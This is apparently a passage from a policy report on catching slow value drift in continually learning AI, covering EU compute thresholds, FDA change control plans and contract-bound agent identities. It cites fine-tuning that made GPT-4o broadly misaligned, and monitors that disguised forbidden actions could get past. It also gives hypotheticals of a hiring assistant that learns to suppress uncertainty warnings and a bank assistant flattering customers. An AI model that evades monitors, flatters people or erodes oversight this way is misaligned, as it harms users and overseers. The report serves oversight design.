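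Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses one third as much computing as the original training. The new provider's duties cover only the modification. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional and notes that the guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission has been able to impose fines under these rules since August 2, 2026.

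Training compute is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much a system's values have changed. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens. Another company would have to train it on about 5 trillion more to reach the threshold. Jan Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned with only 6,000 examples of insecure code. If each example had 500 tokens, that is 3 million tokens, less than a millionth of what this model would need to reach the threshold. An agent that learns only by editing its notes uses no training compute, so it would never reach the threshold.

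Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest testing how well the amount of computing and similar quantities predict changes in a model's behaviour. For each common way of modifying models, researchers would vary the amount of training or data, measure how the models' abilities change, and set a threshold only if these quantities predict the changes well enough. The Commission calls the amount of computing an imperfect proxy for a model's abilities and says it may change its approach.

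### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some future changes to medical devices before they happen. Normally, a manufacturer needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since a change in the law in December 2022, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describe its three parts:

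- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes. It also gives the expected frequency of updates, and whether software will make them automatically.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the results that a new version must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

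The FDA's 2025 guidance keeps this structure. For example, a plan for software that detects skin cancer might allow retraining on images from a new camera if the software still finds at least 90% of cancers in an independent test. A version that finds 88% would fail, and releasing it anyway would probably require a new application. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use.

The FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic and even continuous updates, and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for those updates. It recommends that the device's labelling mention the plan, so that users know the software may change.

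American law also prevents one form of gradual drift. A manufacturer can get many devices cleared by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. If that older device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised before those changes. The changed version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

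This system works best when the manufacturer can name the changes and measure success, as with cancer detection. Writing a plan is harder for a medical chatbot that might become too agreeable. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should evaluate devices that use generative AI and monitor them after release. Other countries may adopt similar plans, and an international forum of medical device regulators has published principles for doing so, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

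### Tying identity to authority

*Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to identify robots and other agents that never stop learning. A code calculated from an agent's weights is out of date after the first update, and a record of its behaviour soon is too. The paper instead ties the agent's identity to a written contract that states the agent's purpose, what it may and may not do, which bodies it may control and who may update it. The agent's public identity is a short code calculated from the contract, and this code changes if anyone alters the contract's text.

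A separate program checks the effects of every action, such as what it would read, change or spend, and blocks any action outside the contract. The agent may learn new skills within those limits. Giving it more authority requires the operator's digital signature, which also changes the public code.

Qin and colleagues tested several monitoring programs against 32 attempts to disguise a forbidden action. A monitor that looked only at the names of actions let 75% of the attempts through, while one that tracked the actions' effects let none through. The test was small, covered only software actions, and was run by the system's designers, who say that nobody has yet shown the whole approach working over an agent's lifetime. The guarantee also depends on the monitor identifying effects correctly, which remains an unsolved problem for agents that can take any kind of action.

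In one test, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave matching answers to all 24 questions, so the test could not have revealed that someone had swapped one model for the other. A larger test might reveal a swap, but any fixed set of questions can miss differences on topics it doesn't cover.

A contract of this kind limits the harm an agent can do after its values change, but it doesn't detect the change. It could stop a bank's assistant from moving money without permission, but not from flattering customers into taking out loans if its job includes giving advice. Operators may also start approving requests without reading them if the agent asks too often.

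### Would any of these rules catch a slow drift in values?

| Rule | What leads to a new assessment or new duties | How a slow drift could escape |
|---|---|---|
| EU rule for high-risk systems | An unforeseen change that affects compliance or purpose | Each update may seem too small to count |
| EU rule for a provider's own general-purpose model | No update creates a new model, but assessment continues if there is systemic risk | The provider may not measure the relevant values |
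| EU rule for someone else's general-purpose model | A significant change, usually judged by computing | Very little training can change values |
| FDA change control plan | A significant change outside the plan | The plan's tests may not cover the behaviour |
| Contract on authority | A request for more authority | The drift may stay within existing authority |

CERRE suggests that regulators could close the gap in the high-risk rule by periodically checking whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. It presents this as an option to weigh against the extra cost to companies, and it generally wants routine updates to stay outside the rule.

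Suppose a hiring assistant warns recruiters about 95% of the rankings it is unsure of. Recruiters dislike the warnings, and the assistant learns from their reactions. After 200 updates, one every five hours for about six weeks, it warns them about only 40% of these rankings, although it can still identify them when asked. The updates use little computing power, and the assistant's purpose, abilities and authority haven't changed. The provider foresaw that it would learn from recruiters' reactions. The drop in warnings could still count as a substantial modification because it makes human oversight harder, but someone would have to notice it first.

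Comparing each version with the one before would not reveal the change. If the decline is steady, the share of warnings falls by less than 0.3 percentage points per update, which is smaller than the random error in a test with 1,000 cases. If the provider instead tested every version against a fixed minimum of 85% before release, the test would block the 37th update, after about eight days. If the same test took two weeks and updates continued while it ran, the share would be down to about 66% by the time the failing result arrived.
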